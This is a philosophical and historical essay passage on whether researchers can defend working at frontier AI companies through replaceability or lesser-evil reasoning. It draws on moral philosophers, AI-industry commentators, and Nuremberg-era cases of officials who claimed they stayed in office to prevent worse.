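Either claim can be true without the other. If superintelligence is coming whatever Anthropic does, and everyone who applies to work there is equally worried about it, the company has a defence, but an employee can't say that her presence improves anything. If instead the company ought to close but won't, and the next candidate for her safety job cares only about the pay, she may have a defence although her employer has none.

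Replaceability is the claim that refusing a job changes little because someone else would do it. At best, this makes taking the job harmless. The lesser-evil defence, which officials on trial at Nuremberg used, is the claim that a person took part in a wrong to prevent a greater one. An insider usually needs both arguments. She has to hold that her work making models more capable matters little, because anyone would do it, and that her safety work matters a great deal, because hardly anyone else would. Both may be true, but she needs a reason to think so, because talent for one kind of research tends to carry over to the other.

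### George the chemist

Bernard Williams, a British philosopher, gave the employee's dilemma its best-known form in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). In his example, George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry. His health is poor, he can't find work, and the strain is harming his small children. An older colleague can get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons. The colleague isn't keen on them either, but he points out that if George refuses, the laboratory will carry on and the job will go to another chemist who has no scruples and will pursue the research more zealously.

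A utilitarian, who judges acts by their consequences for everyone's welfare, has to tell George to accept the job, because his family will be better off and the weapons will come more slowly. Williams doubted that this was the right answer, and he objected even more to how easily the utilitarian reaches it. On the utilitarian view, if George refuses, he is as responsible for what the keen chemist then does as he is for his own acts. Williams called this negative responsibility and rejected it, because he thought each of us is specially responsible for our own acts. George has built part of his life around opposing these weapons. If he must drop that commitment whenever someone else's plans change which choice has the best consequences, he no longer acts from his own convictions, and Williams called this an attack on his integrity.

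The people who will die from weapons that the keen chemist finishes early have a fair complaint against George. He could have delayed those weapons by giving up some peace of mind, but he chose to avoid work he thought was wrong. Williams did not claim that integrity always outweighs saving lives. In a companion case, a traveller called Jim can save nineteen prisoners by shooting a twentieth, and Williams thought that Jim should probably shoot. So on Williams's view, George has a reason to refuse, but enough lives could outweigh it.

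George also differs from most insiders because he has no plan to make the weapons safer and could do good in the laboratory only by working slowly. If an alignment researcher's deepest commitment is to preventing a catastrophe, integrity could be a reason to join. Williams's argument has more force against a pretraining researcher who hates what she is building and stays because her successor would build it faster. Unlike George, she also can't be certain who would get the job if she left.

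### Acts that make no difference alone

Jonathan Glover was more willing than Williams to judge acts by their results. In "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975), he asked when the excuse in his title is true. Refusing can have side effects, such as leading colleagues to refuse too. Glover also concluded that harms too small to notice still count as fractions of the total. He imagined a hundred armed bandits who raid a village and each eat one villager's lunch, so that each has plainly harmed someone. The next week, each bandit takes a single bean from each of a hundred bowls. No villager can notice the loss of one bean, so every bandit says he has harmed nobody, though the village is as hungry as before.

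This argument answers the researcher who says that she is one of a thousand and her share is too small to matter, but not the one who says that she would be replaced. If one bandit stays at home, a hundred beans stay in the bowls, but if another bandit is waiting to take his place, staying at home saves no beans. A replaceable researcher's resignation would likewise matter only through its side effects. These can be large, as when Coxon's resignation drew frank public statements from Hubinger and Marks, but few departures attract that much attention.

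Derek Parfit tried to close this gap in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In his example, two gunmen shoot the same man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Each gunman can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway. Parfit argued that an act that harms nobody by itself can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone. To exclude bystanders, he limited the set to the acts of the smallest group whose members could have spared the victim by all acting differently. A frontier AI company's research staff look like such a group, because there would be no new model if they all refused to work on it.

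A critic can accept that the set of acts is wrong but deny that each act in it is wrong. If everyone else is going to stay, one researcher's departure protects nobody from the harm, and she has to decide what to do given what the others will do. Parfit's principle is also harder to apply when staff can be replaced. If the whole staff resigned and the company hired new people within a month, the smallest group that could have prevented the harm would include those new people, who have done nothing yet. His principle works best where skills are so scarce that no replacements are available.

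Parfit also described a mistake that leads people to overestimate the good they do. A hundred miners are trapped, and four people standing on a platform can raise the lift that saves them. Three are already on their way, and another is ready to be the fourth if you aren't. You could instead go elsewhere and save ten people by yourself. Joining the three would save no additional miners, and the ten would die. The mistake is to credit yourself with a quarter of the miners, or 25 lives, and conclude that joining does more good than saving the ten. An insider who discounts the harm she does because someone else would have done it has to discount the good in the same way.

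### Replaceability as career advice

William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism and 80,000 Hours, used this reasoning to defend a career strategy in "Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference" (2014). He argued that someone who wants to do good may achieve more by taking a lucrative job, even a morally controversial one, and giving away much of the salary than by working for a charity. If she turns down a job at a harmful bank, the bank will hire someone who does about as much harm and probably gives away much less. Taking the job therefore changes the total harm only by the difference between her harm and her replacement's, while almost all of her donations are extra.

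This assumes that the bank has a fixed number of jobs. In most labour markets an additional willing worker slightly lowers pay, so employers hire more people while some other candidates go elsewhere. The number of extra people in work for each new worker is roughly

e_D / (e_D + e_S)

where e_D is how strongly hiring responds to pay and e_S is how strongly the number of candidates does. With a fixed number of jobs, e_D is zero and a refusal changes nothing. If the two are equal, each refusal leaves the industry half a worker smaller. A frontier AI company that would hire every researcher above a certain standard has a very high e_D, so a refusal costs it nearly a whole researcher.

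A few people may be close to irreplaceable. In an online discussion of AI companies, one contributor argued that breakthroughs have often come from small teams whose direction was unpopular until it succeeded, and asked what would have happened if Alec Radford had not pursued GPT, the line of models behind ChatGPT. The contributor allowed that someone else might have had the idea a month later but did not believe it. This cannot be tested, but the researchers whom companies compete hardest to hire can least easily argue that they are replaceable.

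The argument also depends on what the person who misses out on the job does instead. Taking the job may send him to a rival's pretraining team, or it may keep him out of the industry, for example if he becomes a chemistry teacher. An insider who says that she is keeping a careless person out of her company therefore needs to consider where he works now.

MacAskill had become more cautious by 2017, when he and Benjamin Todd advised readers of 80,000 Hours that taking a seriously harmful job for a greater good is a mistake in the vast majority of cases. Their advice concerned work that is harmful in itself, so it applies more to pretraining than to alignment.

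### The race defence

Joe Carlsmith defends the company's version of the argument with unusual frankness. He is a philosopher who left the grantmaker Open Philanthropy in late 2025 to help design Claude's character at Anthropic. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) gives a double-digit probability that technology like Anthropic's will destroy humanity's entire future. He thinks that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk, and that no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence. In his view, the best available plan is to get lucky or have AI systems solve the problem.

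He does not think that medical and economic benefits justify going ahead at this level of risk. He argues that even a selfish person who cared only about people alive today would probably do better to wait at least a few years for safety research to advance. The only possible justification left for trying to build superintelligence now is that someone else may build it anyway. He adds that people can misuse this justification, for example by saying that others will build it and they want to be part of the action.

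The race defence therefore depends on whether the world is safer with the company than without it. Suppose, with invented figures, that the company has a 30 per cent chance of reaching superintelligence first, and that its system would carry a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe while a rival's would carry 20 per cent. The company's presence then lowers the overall risk from 20 per cent to 17. But if its presence also makes everyone hurry, and this adds 4 percentage points to the risk whoever wins, the total rises to 21 per cent and the world would be safer without the company. The case for Anthropic depends on how much safer it is than its rivals and how much it speeds them up, and nobody has measured either.

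Carlsmith judges that Anthropic probably does more good than harm. A leading company can do research on the most advanced models and publish it, show the public alarming behaviour in its own systems, set standards for the industry, and support regulation. He feels worse when he imagines today's industry without Anthropic. But he admits that this comparison depends on what all of Anthropic's staff would otherwise be doing, and he distrusts predictions that the company will do the right thing when doing so would be ruinously expensive.

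Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives a different account of how the company helps. In an essay of November 2026, he wrote that Anthropic's "race to the top" means showing that responsible practices are possible and using market pressure to spread them, not building safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them to join, and he reports that those companies then take much more interest in the practice. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the recruiting method but answers that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence, which leads other companies to race. He adds that a company could set an example from second place. If he is right, Amodei's argument is a reason to have a careful company near the front, but not a reason for that company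 to try to win.

Being ahead matters more if the company plans to use its lead. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) infers from Anthropic's conduct that it means to build the most capable AI it can control, pause to use its lead for alignment research, and then resume development. CA23 thinks Anthropic has probably improved some competitors' safety practices, but estimates that its lead would be less than a month, which is very little time to solve alignment.

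The industry is also partly responsible for the premise that someone else will build it. The Week's *Anthropic* reports that the company raised $81 billion in a November 2026 share offering and will use the money to buy computing power to reach recursive self-improvement before its rivals. The same article quotes Charlie Warzel of The Atlantic, who objects to the industry's talk of unstoppable progress and writes that no vision of the future is inevitable. He is right that the prediction encourages spending and the spending makes the prediction more likely to come true. But a company could accept this and still see no point in stopping alone if it believed others would continue regardless.

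Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants governments to halt the race, accepts for the sake of argument that the companies cannot stop racing. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), he says he has no confident answer to whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone because you think you can build it more safely. But he argues that anyone who takes on that responsibility takes on an even greater one to do everything in their power to "change the circumstances". Since the circumstances are the race itself, this duty amounts to trying to end the race or make it safe to leave.

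The point is strong because it follows from the defence itself. Someone who says they are racing only because nobody can stop the race should keep looking for a way to stop it. Amodei does call for legislation, including independently audited risk reports, and opposes federal rules that would stop American states from going further. But he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then develop powerful AI first. Mowshowitz would like him to say whether a pause that included every relevant country would be desirable. Someone who would want to keep racing even then is relying on the benefits of the technology rather than on the race defence.

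Soares is writing about company leaders, who have far more power over the race than an employee does. An insider who uses the race defence takes on the same duty in proportion to what she can do. Carlsmith partly meets this duty. In his replies under the LessWrong copy of *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he supports the right kind of global prohibition on superintelligence until people understand far better how to build it safely. However, he had not signed a public statement calling for a prohibition, because he had doubts about its requirement of strong public support. Several employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed it. Restraining the race was also not the focus of his new job.

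### A good job at a harmful company

Carlsmith thinks that working at Anthropic could still be right even if the race defence fails and the company makes the world more dangerous. He accepts that an employee normally strengthens whatever the organisation is already doing, so the typical employee of a harmful organisation does harm. But a particular person's work may have the opposite effect. He knows people at companies he considers much more likely than Anthropic to be harmful, and he thinks some of them are doing good and are right to be there.

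Carlsmith separates the question of whether the results are good from whether taking the job is permissible. Some moral rules forbid an act even when it would produce the best results, and working for a company that endangers everyone might break one. He relies on a reasonably strong intuition that people such as Hubinger are right to work where they do, and doesn't argue that their work breaks no such rule. Readers who share the intuition will find this enough to show that a company can be harmful without it being wrong to work there, but it gives other readers no reason to change their minds.

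Greg_Colbourn, replying on the Effective Altruism Forum, said that Carlsmith's post fully justifies not working at Anthropic but concludes the opposite. He also complained that Carlsmith ignores the option of opposing the company, for example by working for an international treaty. That is too harsh, since Carlsmith does discuss whether people should work on restraining AI from outside. He answers that a pause is mostly useful for buying time, so someone also has to learn how to make the systems safe, and that companies can help bring about restraint. But he chooses not to explain how he compared the job with his alternatives, so readers can't check the comparison his choice depends on.

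### Acting on a policy that others share

A researcher's decision may also be evidence of what other people like her will decide. In a prisoner's dilemma, for example, two companies would both rather that neither raced than that both did, but each gains by racing whatever the other does, so both race. If they reason in the same way, however, each can expect the other to reach the same decision. On some theories of rational choice, each should then choose as if it were choosing for both, and stop racing.

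Carlsmith denies that this obliges Anthropic to shut down. Some current and potential competitors profess views that suggest they would continue whatever anyone else did. They don't follow the reasoning Anthropic would be using, so Anthropic can't assume that its choice would determine theirs. This is a good reply if he has read those companies correctly, though statements made during a race are poor evidence of what a company would do under an enforceable agreement.

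He raises the same question about employees but declines to work through it. The answer may be different for them. Other worried researchers are the people most likely to reason as a worried researcher does, and many of them are considering offers from the same few companies. If she accepts an offer because she would be better than her replacement, the others will probably accept for the same reason. She should therefore compare a company that all of them join with one that none of them join.

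If all the worried researchers refused to join, the company would lose some of its strongest researchers, most of the people likely to recognise a dangerous model, and much of the reputation for safety that helps it recruit and reassure lawmakers. Careless candidates would still take the jobs, just as Carlsmith's reckless companies would keep racing. Joining is the better policy if those candidates could keep the company at the frontier by themselves, because someone worried should be there to watch. Refusing is better if they couldn't, because the worried researchers are the ones keeping the company at the frontier.

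Carlsmith acknowledges another drawback of the shared policy. Anthropic already employs so many people concerned about safety that their thinking may become too uniform, fewer of them are free to criticise the company, and governments and non-profits have too few of them. He accepts that he adds to the problem by joining. Even if each of these employees was right that the job was the best use of their own time, the field could still be worse off because they all took it.

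### The assumptions behind "better me"

In 2025, Joe Rogero advised software engineers never to work at a frontier AI company. He thinks these companies mainly produce research that makes models more capable, that none is on track to make them safe, and that joining one is by default one of the most serious mistakes a person can make. In his view, someone who argues "better me than the alternative" assumes that she will not advance capabilities more than another engineer would, that her work will improve safety, and that she could do nothing more useful outside these companies.

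Rogero grants that the first assumption may be true, but says he would not want humanity's future to depend on him not being too good at his job. Companies hire people who are likely to be better than the next candidate, and a researcher who is 10 per cent better than that candidate at making models capable does 10 per cent more of what she fears. He expects commercial pressure to turn most of her safety work towards the next product. He thinks the third assumption is wrong, since many policymakers are privately worried, most Americans support regulation, and a crisis can change policy fast.

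Rogero's last objection is the most useful to someone with a job offer. He argues that anyone a frontier AI company would hire as a researcher is probably already able to do good research elsewhere, so she should compare the job with her best alternative as well as comparing herself with her replacement. This doesn't show that everyone should turn such a job down, because some safety research needs access to the most advanced models. Rogero himself credits Anthropic and Google DeepMind with landmark work of this kind, though he thinks it is too little and too late.

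### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A researcher is offered a job that is partly capability work and partly safety work. The capability work will cause 800 expected deaths, meaning the number of people who would die multiplied by the change in the probability of their dying. The safety work will prevent 1,600. If she declines, her replacement will do 80 per cent as much capability work, causing 640 expected deaths, and 25 per cent as much safety work, preventing 400.

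Compared with the person who would otherwise take the job, she causes 160 more deaths (800 minus 640) and prevents 1,200 more (1,600 minus 400), so her taking it saves a net 1,040 lives. Her own work, without that comparison, saves a net 800. The job looks better once she allows for a replacement, who would cause most of the same harm but prevent only a quarter as many deaths.

If the safety work is only a tenth as useful as she believes, she saves 160 lives and the replacement would have saved 40. She therefore prevents 120 deaths but still adds 160, a net loss of 40 lives. She breaks even if the work is about 13 per cent as useful as she thinks. An error of a factor of ten is easy to make, because a researcher who finds a flaw in a model can't tell whether she has prevented a thousand deaths or none.

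The comparison also depends on the assumption that the company would certainly fill the job. If the chance is only 50%, the comparison should count only half of the harm and half of the good that the replacement would do.

| If she declines | Safety work as useful as she believes | Safety work a tenth as useful |
|---|---|---|
| The company fills the job | +1,040 | −40 |
| There is an even chance that it fills the job | +920 | −340 |
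| The job stays empty | +800 | −640 |

Taking the job is right in every row if her safety work is as good as she believes. If it isn't, taking the job does harm, but the harm is small rather than serious when someone else would certainly have filled the post. The replaceability argument therefore supports her defence most when she is wrong about her usefulness, and it may fail for the most talented researchers, whom the company would find hardest to replace.

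The result also depends on her low opinion of the replacement. If he would do 90 per cent of her safety work, the balance is zero even if the work is as useful as she believes. If she could save 1,100 expected lives at an independent research group, she should go there, even though staying would save an expected 1,040.

Some insiders think about their work in these terms. An Anthropic employee who works on making models more capable has written that the work probably reduces the risk of extinction, but has about a 25 per cent chance of being a horrible and immensely harmful mistake. At those odds, the work is worth doing only if the good it does if the employee is right is more than a third of the harm it does if the employee is wrong. That may be the case, but the employee would still be taking a large gamble with the lives of people who have not been asked.

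### Why a positive balance does not settle complicity

Even if the balance is plus 1,040, the researcher has still done capability work that is expected to cause 800 deaths. Having a ready replacement makes no difference under Gardner's test, which is whether the company used the researcher's work, or Kutz's, which is whether she meant to take part. It may make her contribution less central on Lepora and Goodin's scale, and so reduce her blame, but she has still contributed. Similarly, a getaway driver who took the job because the gang's other driver runs people over has still taken part in the robbery, even though he made the streets safer.

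The balance belongs to a later step, where Lepora and Goodin weigh the blame for contributing against the good that came of it, and it can count for a great deal there. When the risk is extinction, the people she endangers are also the people she protects. If her presence lowers everyone's chance of dying, nobody would have been safer if she had refused the job, and it is hard to see who could complain that she took it. Those people could still ask what she did about a company she believed had no right to put them at risk.

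They could also ask whether the capability work was necessary. A lesser-evil defence covers only the harm that a person had to do to prevent something worse. If the company would have hired her to do the safety work alone, the 1,600 lives she saved do nothing to justify the 800.

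## Nuremberg: officials who said they stayed to prevent worse

After 1945, officials of Nazi Germany repeatedly raised the lesser-evil defence before Allied judges. One of them had better evidence for it than an insider is likely to have, because the replacement he feared did arrive and behaved as badly as he had predicted. The best-known court was the International Military Tribunal at Nuremberg, where American, British, French and Soviet judges tried the regime's leaders in 1945 and 1946. American military tribunals then held twelve more trials in the city, and British and German courts tried other cases elsewhere.

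The American tribunals applied Control Council Law No. 10, which the four occupying powers enacted in December 1945. Under this law, a person was guilty of a crime if he had committed it, been an accessory to it, ordered or abetted it, or taken "a consenting part" in it. A superior's orders did not free him from responsibility, but they could earn him a lighter sentence. The law did not mention people who took part in crimes in order to limit them, so the judges had to decide how to treat such people.

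### Franz Schlegelberger and the worse man

Franz Schlegelberger, a judge who had written several law books, became State Secretary in the Reich Ministry of Justice in 1931. He ran the ministry from the minister's death in January 1941 until August 1942. He had joined the Nazi Party only in 1938, on Hitler's orders, and he testified that he had never attended a party meeting.

His record in office was much worse than this suggests. According to Military Tribunal III's *Opinion and Judgment*, which closed the Justice Case in December 1947, he wrote the draft on which the December 1941 law against Poles and Jews was based. In 1942 alone, the courts convicted 61,836 people under that law. He signed the decree that made the courts try the victims of Hitler's Night and Fog order, under which civilians from occupied countries disappeared into Germany. He cancelled the conviction of a policeman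 who had beaten a confession out of a farmhand. While the regime was deporting German Jews to the East, he proposed making fertile people with two Jewish grandparents choose between sterilisation and deportation. At Hitler's request, he ordered the death of a Jewish man named Luftgas. Famous Trials' *United States of America v. Alstötter et al* adds that Luftgas was accused of hoarding eggs and was originally sentenced to two and a half years in prison.

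Schlegelberger said in his defence that Heinrich Himmler, who controlled the SS and the police, had been trying to take over the work of the courts. He argued that if he had resigned, a worse man would have replaced him and Himmler would have taken over that work. The judges agreed that Himmler was attacking the courts and found "much truth" in Schlegelberger's prediction. Less than a month after taking office, his successor, Otto Thierack, agreed with Himmler that the ministry would hand over certain convicts to the SS to be worked to death. A former ministry official swore that the authorities marked about 12,000 prison inmates for transfer to the police.

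The court nevertheless convicted Schlegelberger of war crimes and crimes against humanity and sentenced him to life in prison. It said that his defence fitted neither truth, logic nor the circumstances. The judges could consistently accept his forecast and still reject the conclusion he drew from it. They found that he had kept the ministry in Hitler's favour by taking over "the dirty work" himself. He had protected the ministry's control of the courts but had used the courts to persecute many of the people whom Himmler's police would have persecuted.

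The judges did not try to estimate how many people he had saved. They wrote that the smaller scale of his persecution was "cold comfort to the survivors". A defender could reply that the survival of the people whom Thierack would have handed over a year earlier also matters. The court had no direct answer to this, but it argued that turning courts into instruments of murder does a kind of damage that open atrocities do not, because it corrupts the institution people rely on for protection.

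The tribunal also argued that Schlegelberger had helped to bring about what he feared. The judges asked why the police should not kill tens of thousands once the courts were killing thousands. This is a plausible account of how officials get used to killing, but it is weak as history, because Himmler's men were already murdering Jews on an enormous scale in the occupied Soviet Union while Schlegelberger still ran the Ministry of Justice, and they had not needed a precedent from it.

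The judges believed that he loathed what he did, and they called him a tragic character, but they wrote that "he resigned too late." Hitler gave him 100,000 Reichsmarks as a leaving present. He left prison in 1951 and drew a generous pension until he died.

Several of the men on trial with him also said they had stayed to hold Himmler back, but claimed not to have known what happened in his camps. Military Tribunal III thought a man could hardly use both defences, since he must have known something about the evil he claimed to be resisting. It added, "One man can keep a secret, two men may, but thousands, never." For the same reason, an insider at an AI company can't claim both to have stayed to prevent harm and to have known nothing about it.

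The court asked whether each defendant had consciously taken part in the persecution or consented to it, and it acquitted four of the fourteen men it judged. One of the four, the prosecutor Paul Barnickel, wrote in his diary in 1933 that excluding Jewish lawyers overnight was "terrible brutality", and then prosecuted for the regime for years. The court convicted Josef Altstötter, a senior official in the ministry, only of belonging to the SS while knowing about its crimes. The International Military Tribunal had already declared the SS a criminal organisation. The court held that Altstötter had lent the SS his good name as a jurist and so helped to hide its deeds from the German people, and it sentenced him to five years in prison.

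### Ernst von Weizsäcker and the missing objection

Ernst von Weizsäcker was State Secretary in the German Foreign Office from 1938 to 1943, which made him its highest career official. He said he had stayed to work for peace and to help the resistance against Hitler. In April 1949 the tribunal in the Ministries Case convicted him on two counts, one concerning the occupation of the Czech lands in March 1939 and the other the deportation of Jews, and sentenced him to seven years in prison. It acquitted him of taking part in the aggression against thirteen countries, including Poland, France and the Soviet Union, although he was a senior diplomat throughout.

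Weizsäcker asked the court to correct its judgment. After the three judges re-examined the record, Military Tribunal IV's *Orders and Memoranda on the Motions of Individual Defendants* (December 1949) set aside the first conviction, upheld the second and cut his sentence to five years.

On the Czech charge, the judges still thought he had known what Hitler was planning, though perhaps not when or how Hitler would do it. They thought his attempts to warn Britain and France were half-hearted, because he expected neither country to fight over the Czechs and so saw less danger for Germany. He admitted that some statements in his official papers were false. But he had not planned the invasion, advised it or helped to carry it out, and the judges concluded that he had not tried to deceive the Czechs or lulled the British and French into feeling safe. They wrote that they would have had to convict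 him if he had attempted such a deception. They ruled on the legal effect of what he did and expressly left his morality aside.

The deportation charge depended on a single reply. In March 1942 the police asked whether the Foreign Office objected to deporting 6,000 Jews from France to Auschwitz. Weizsäcker's colleague Ernst Woermann approved an answer saying the office had no misgivings, and Weizsäcker changed it to say the office had no objections. He later argued that the police had already made their decision, so his answer could not have mattered. He also said he had not known about the extermination programme at Auschwitz.

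The judges rejected Weizsäcker's plea of ignorance. The Germans deported some 600 Dutch Jews in 1941, and that October he received a report that more than 400 of them, mostly young men, were already dead. The lists showed that the deaths fell on particular days. He may not have known about the gas chambers, but the court was sure he knew that deportation meant death.

Weizsäcker also claimed that objecting would have been futile, which is the version of the replaceability argument that an insider is most likely to need. The judges rejected this too. They wrote that it was "idle to speculate" about whether anyone would have listened, and that there was a "vast difference between saying 'no' and saying 'no objection.'" The Foreign Office was the only department whose job was to advise the government on international law. If Weizsäcker had said that the deportation was illegal and the police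 had gone ahead anyway, he would have done his duty and the court would have cleared him.

An objection from Weizsäcker might have had some effect. The police had asked the Foreign Office for its view, which suggests that the answer had some value to them, and an official who never objects can't find out whether his objections would work. This weakens the criticism that the court rewarded an empty gesture and cared more about Weizsäcker's personal innocence than about the people being deported. That criticism assumes that objecting would have saved nobody and would have cost him a post from which he could help the resistance.

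In its original judgment of April 1949, the tribunal answered the claim of resistance more generally. It held that nobody may consent to murder in the hope of eventually getting rid of the chief murderer, because the murder is happening now and the benefit is only a hope. The judges also held that kindness to particular people does not excuse crimes against many others whom the official never met.

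The judges disagreed. Leon Powers thought the Foreign Office could object to a deportation only if it would cause trouble abroad, and that Weizsäcker's answer merely acknowledged that the ministry had no such grounds. William Christianson, who presided, thought Weizsäcker was guilty on both counts and said that rereading the evidence on the Czech charge had made him more certain. Robert Maguire, whose vote decided both results, changed his mind about the Czech charge but not about the deportations. The American High Commissioner released Weizsäcker in October 1950. A few months later, the High Commissioner reduced the sentences of eight defendants in the Ministries Case, according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Subsequent Nuremberg Proceedings, Case #11*.

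Weizsäcker's account of his resistance was also hard to check. He and many of his witnesses were vague about dates, names and what people had said. Under cross-examination, he agreed that he had not mentioned resisting when he testified in an earlier trial or when he wrote statements to help his former subordinates. He explained that he did not like the limelight. That may have been true, and someone plotting against a dictator has good reason not to write it down. But the court had little more than recollections of his resistance to weigh against written evidence of his work for the regime.

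### Wolfram Sievers, who said he was a secret agent

Wolfram Sievers made a stronger claim than Weizsäcker. He was the business manager of the Ahnenerbe, an SS research organisation, and helped arrange experiments on concentration camp prisoners. He also helped an anatomist at Strasbourg obtain a collection of Jewish skeletons, for which the SS murdered 86 people. At the Medical Case, which ended in August 1947, he told the judges that he had belonged to a resistance group since before the war, and that its leader, Friedrich Hielscher, had sent him into the SS to get close to Himmler. Hielscher confirmed this in court.

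The judges found that Sievers's story would not excuse him even if it were true. He had run the programme through which the murders took place, and they held that belonging to the resistance gives nobody permission to commit crimes, least of all against the people it is meant to protect. They sentenced him to death, and he was hanged in June 1948.

This is the clearest rejection of good motives as a defence in any of these cases, because the court didn't need to doubt Sievers's sincerity. But his defence was weak even if good motives could have excused him, because the resistance group never killed Himmler and Sievers could not show that helping with the experiments had saved anyone.

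### The asylum doctors and the case for staying

Some German doctors could show that they had saved people. In 1940 and 1941, officials in Berlin ran a programme that killed about 70,000 asylum patients, many of them mentally ill or disabled. The officials chose the victims largely from forms that the asylums had filled in, then sent the asylums lists of patients to be transported. Doctors at some asylums opposed the killings but thought that if they refused, the authorities would replace them with committed Nazis who would spare nobody. They stayed, struck as many names as they could off the lists, and let the other patients go to their deaths.

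After the war, prosecutors charged several of these doctors with helping to commit murder. In 1949 the Supreme Court for the British Zone, the highest German criminal court there, held that the doctors had acted unlawfully, because saving some patients could not justify killing other innocent ones. But it was willing to leave a doctor unpunished if he had cooperated only to save patients and had no other way to save them. In the terms used earlier, such a doctor had something close to an excuse but no justification.

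The legal scholar Hans Welzel illustrated the problem in 1951 with a runaway goods train about to hit a crowded passenger train. A railwayman switches the goods train onto a side track, where it kills a few workers. Welzel thought the law should excuse the railwayman and the doctors, even though what they did was wrong.

Hellmuth von Weber, a professor of criminal law at Bonn, went further in defending people who stayed. In a 1948 article, read to the judges at another of the American trials and reproduced in Mazal Library's *Nuernberg Military Tribunal Volume VIII*, he imagined an official who receives a criminal order. The official first thinks of refusing, whatever the danger to himself, but then realises, correctly, that his replacement will simply obey. He stays because he can reduce the harm the order does, even if he can't stop it.

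Von Weber argued that we cannot reproach this official, because every choice he had involved some wrong and he picked the smallest one. Leaving would have kept him from taking part but allowed the greater evil. Von Weber added that staying often takes more courage than leaving, and that men of principle had prevented much harm this way under the Nazis. He answered the objection that the crimes would have been impossible if every official had refused by arguing that a criminal court judges one person, who could not make all the others refuse.

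This is a good defence of the asylum doctor who saves patients he could not have saved by leaving, but it helps Schlegelberger much less. He drafted a persecuting law on his own initiative after hearing what Hitler wanted, while von Weber's official softens an order he has received. The defence also assumes that the official is right about what would happen without him, and if he is wrong, he has taken part in a crime without preventing anything worse.

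Legal scholars continue the same dispute. *Complicity and Lesser Evils* (Luban, 2021) examines two lawyers whom no Allied court tried. Helmuth James von Moltke worked on the military's legal staff and used his position to oppose the Nazis, who hanged him in 1945. Bernhard Lösener was a convinced Nazi who advised the Interior Ministry on its Jewish policy and later said that he had secretly worked to limit the persecution. Luban thinks both have some claim to have reduced the evil, and uses their careers to question the philosopher Hannah Arendt's view that staying in office always amounts to support. In a reply, Leora Bilsky and Natalie Davidson object that he focuses too much on individuals and too little on the structure they worked in. Von Weber may be right that a criminal court should judge one official at a time. But someone deciding whether to stay can also consider the combined effect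 of many similar officials, because a ministry full of reluctant experts may function better than one full of fanatics.

### Defendants whom the courts cleared or treated leniently

Hjalmar Schacht was the most prominent defendant the International Military Tribunal acquitted. As president of Germany's central bank from 1933 and economics minister from 1934, he arranged much of the funding for Hitler's rearmament. He said he wanted Germany to be as strong as its neighbours, that he had tried to slow the spending once it went beyond that, and that he later joined plots to remove Hitler. Hitler dismissed him from the bank in January 1939 but kept him as a minister without duties until 1943. The Gestapo arrested him after the July 1944 attempt to kill Hitler, and he spent the rest of the war in custody.

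The tribunal acquitted Schacht in October 1946, over the Soviet judge's dissent, because rearmament was not in itself a crime and the prosecution had not convinced the other judges that he armed Germany knowing Hitler meant to wage aggressive war. A German denazification court later sentenced him to eight years in a labour camp, but he won his appeal in 1948. His acquittal at Nuremberg is no precedent for the lesser-evil defence, because the tribunal was not sure he had knowingly joined in a crime and so did not need to decide whether his good intentions could have excused one.

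Konstantin von Neurath received some credit for limiting harm. He was foreign minister until 1938, and in 1939 became Reich Protector of Bohemia and Moravia, head of the German administration in the occupied Czech lands. He argued that he had taken these posts to keep German policy moderate. The International Military Tribunal convicted him on all four counts because he knew that officials under his authority were committing crimes. But it accepted that he had got the police to release many arrested Czechs, including students. In September 1941 Hitler told him that he was too lenient and that Reinhard Heydrich, the head of the security police, was coming to Prague. Neurath tried to change Hitler's mind and offered to resign. When Hitler refused, Neurath went on leave and would not act as Protector again. The tribunal counted this conduct in mitigation and sentenced him to fifteen years. He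 left prison in 1954 because of poor health.

Joachim Drosihn's case is the most useful to ordinary employees, because he worked for a private company. Tesch & Stabenow, a pest-control firm in Hamburg, sold Zyklon B, a poison commonly used to kill lice and other insects. The SS used it to murder people at Auschwitz. In March 1946 a British military court tried the owner, Bruno Tesch, his deputy, Karl Weinbacher, and Drosihn, the firm's senior gassing technician, for supplying the gas knowing how the SS would use it. The court sentenced Tesch and Weinbacher to death and acquitted Drosihn.

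The court gave no written reasons, as was normal for such a court. But the judge advocate, a lawyer who advised its members, had told them to consider whether Drosihn could have influenced or prevented the supply to Auschwitz. If he could not, even knowing what the SS did with the gas would not make him guilty. Weinbacher was also an employee, but he had authority to run the business when Tesch was travelling.

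### What the courts asked

The judges did not all apply the same law, and several of the disputes were about facts. Still, the results follow a pattern.

| Defendant | Criminal act of his own | Knowledge of the crime | Harm prevented | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schlegelberger | Yes | Yes | Perhaps an earlier takeover by the police | Life; released in 1951 |
| Weizsäcker, Czech charge | No, on review | Yes | None shown | Conviction set aside |
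| Weizsäcker, deportations | Yes | Yes | None shown | Conviction upheld; five years |
| Sievers | Yes | Yes | None shown | Death |
| Schacht | Not proved | Not proved | Not decisive | Acquitted |
| Neurath | Yes | Yes | Prison for some Czechs | Fifteen years, after mitigation |
| Drosihn | No | Not decisive | No power to prevent any | Acquitted |
| Asylum doctors | Yes | Yes | Deaths of some patients | Unlawful, but could go unpunished |

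Guilt depended mainly on whether the defendant had committed a criminal act himself. Holding office was not enough, or Weizsäcker would have been guilty of every invasion that happened while he was a senior diplomat. Inner disapproval of a crime was no defence for someone who had helped with it, which Military Tribunal IV called a fundamental principle of criminal law. But the act could be very small. Weizsäcker's was approving a few words in reply to a question he had a duty to answer properly.

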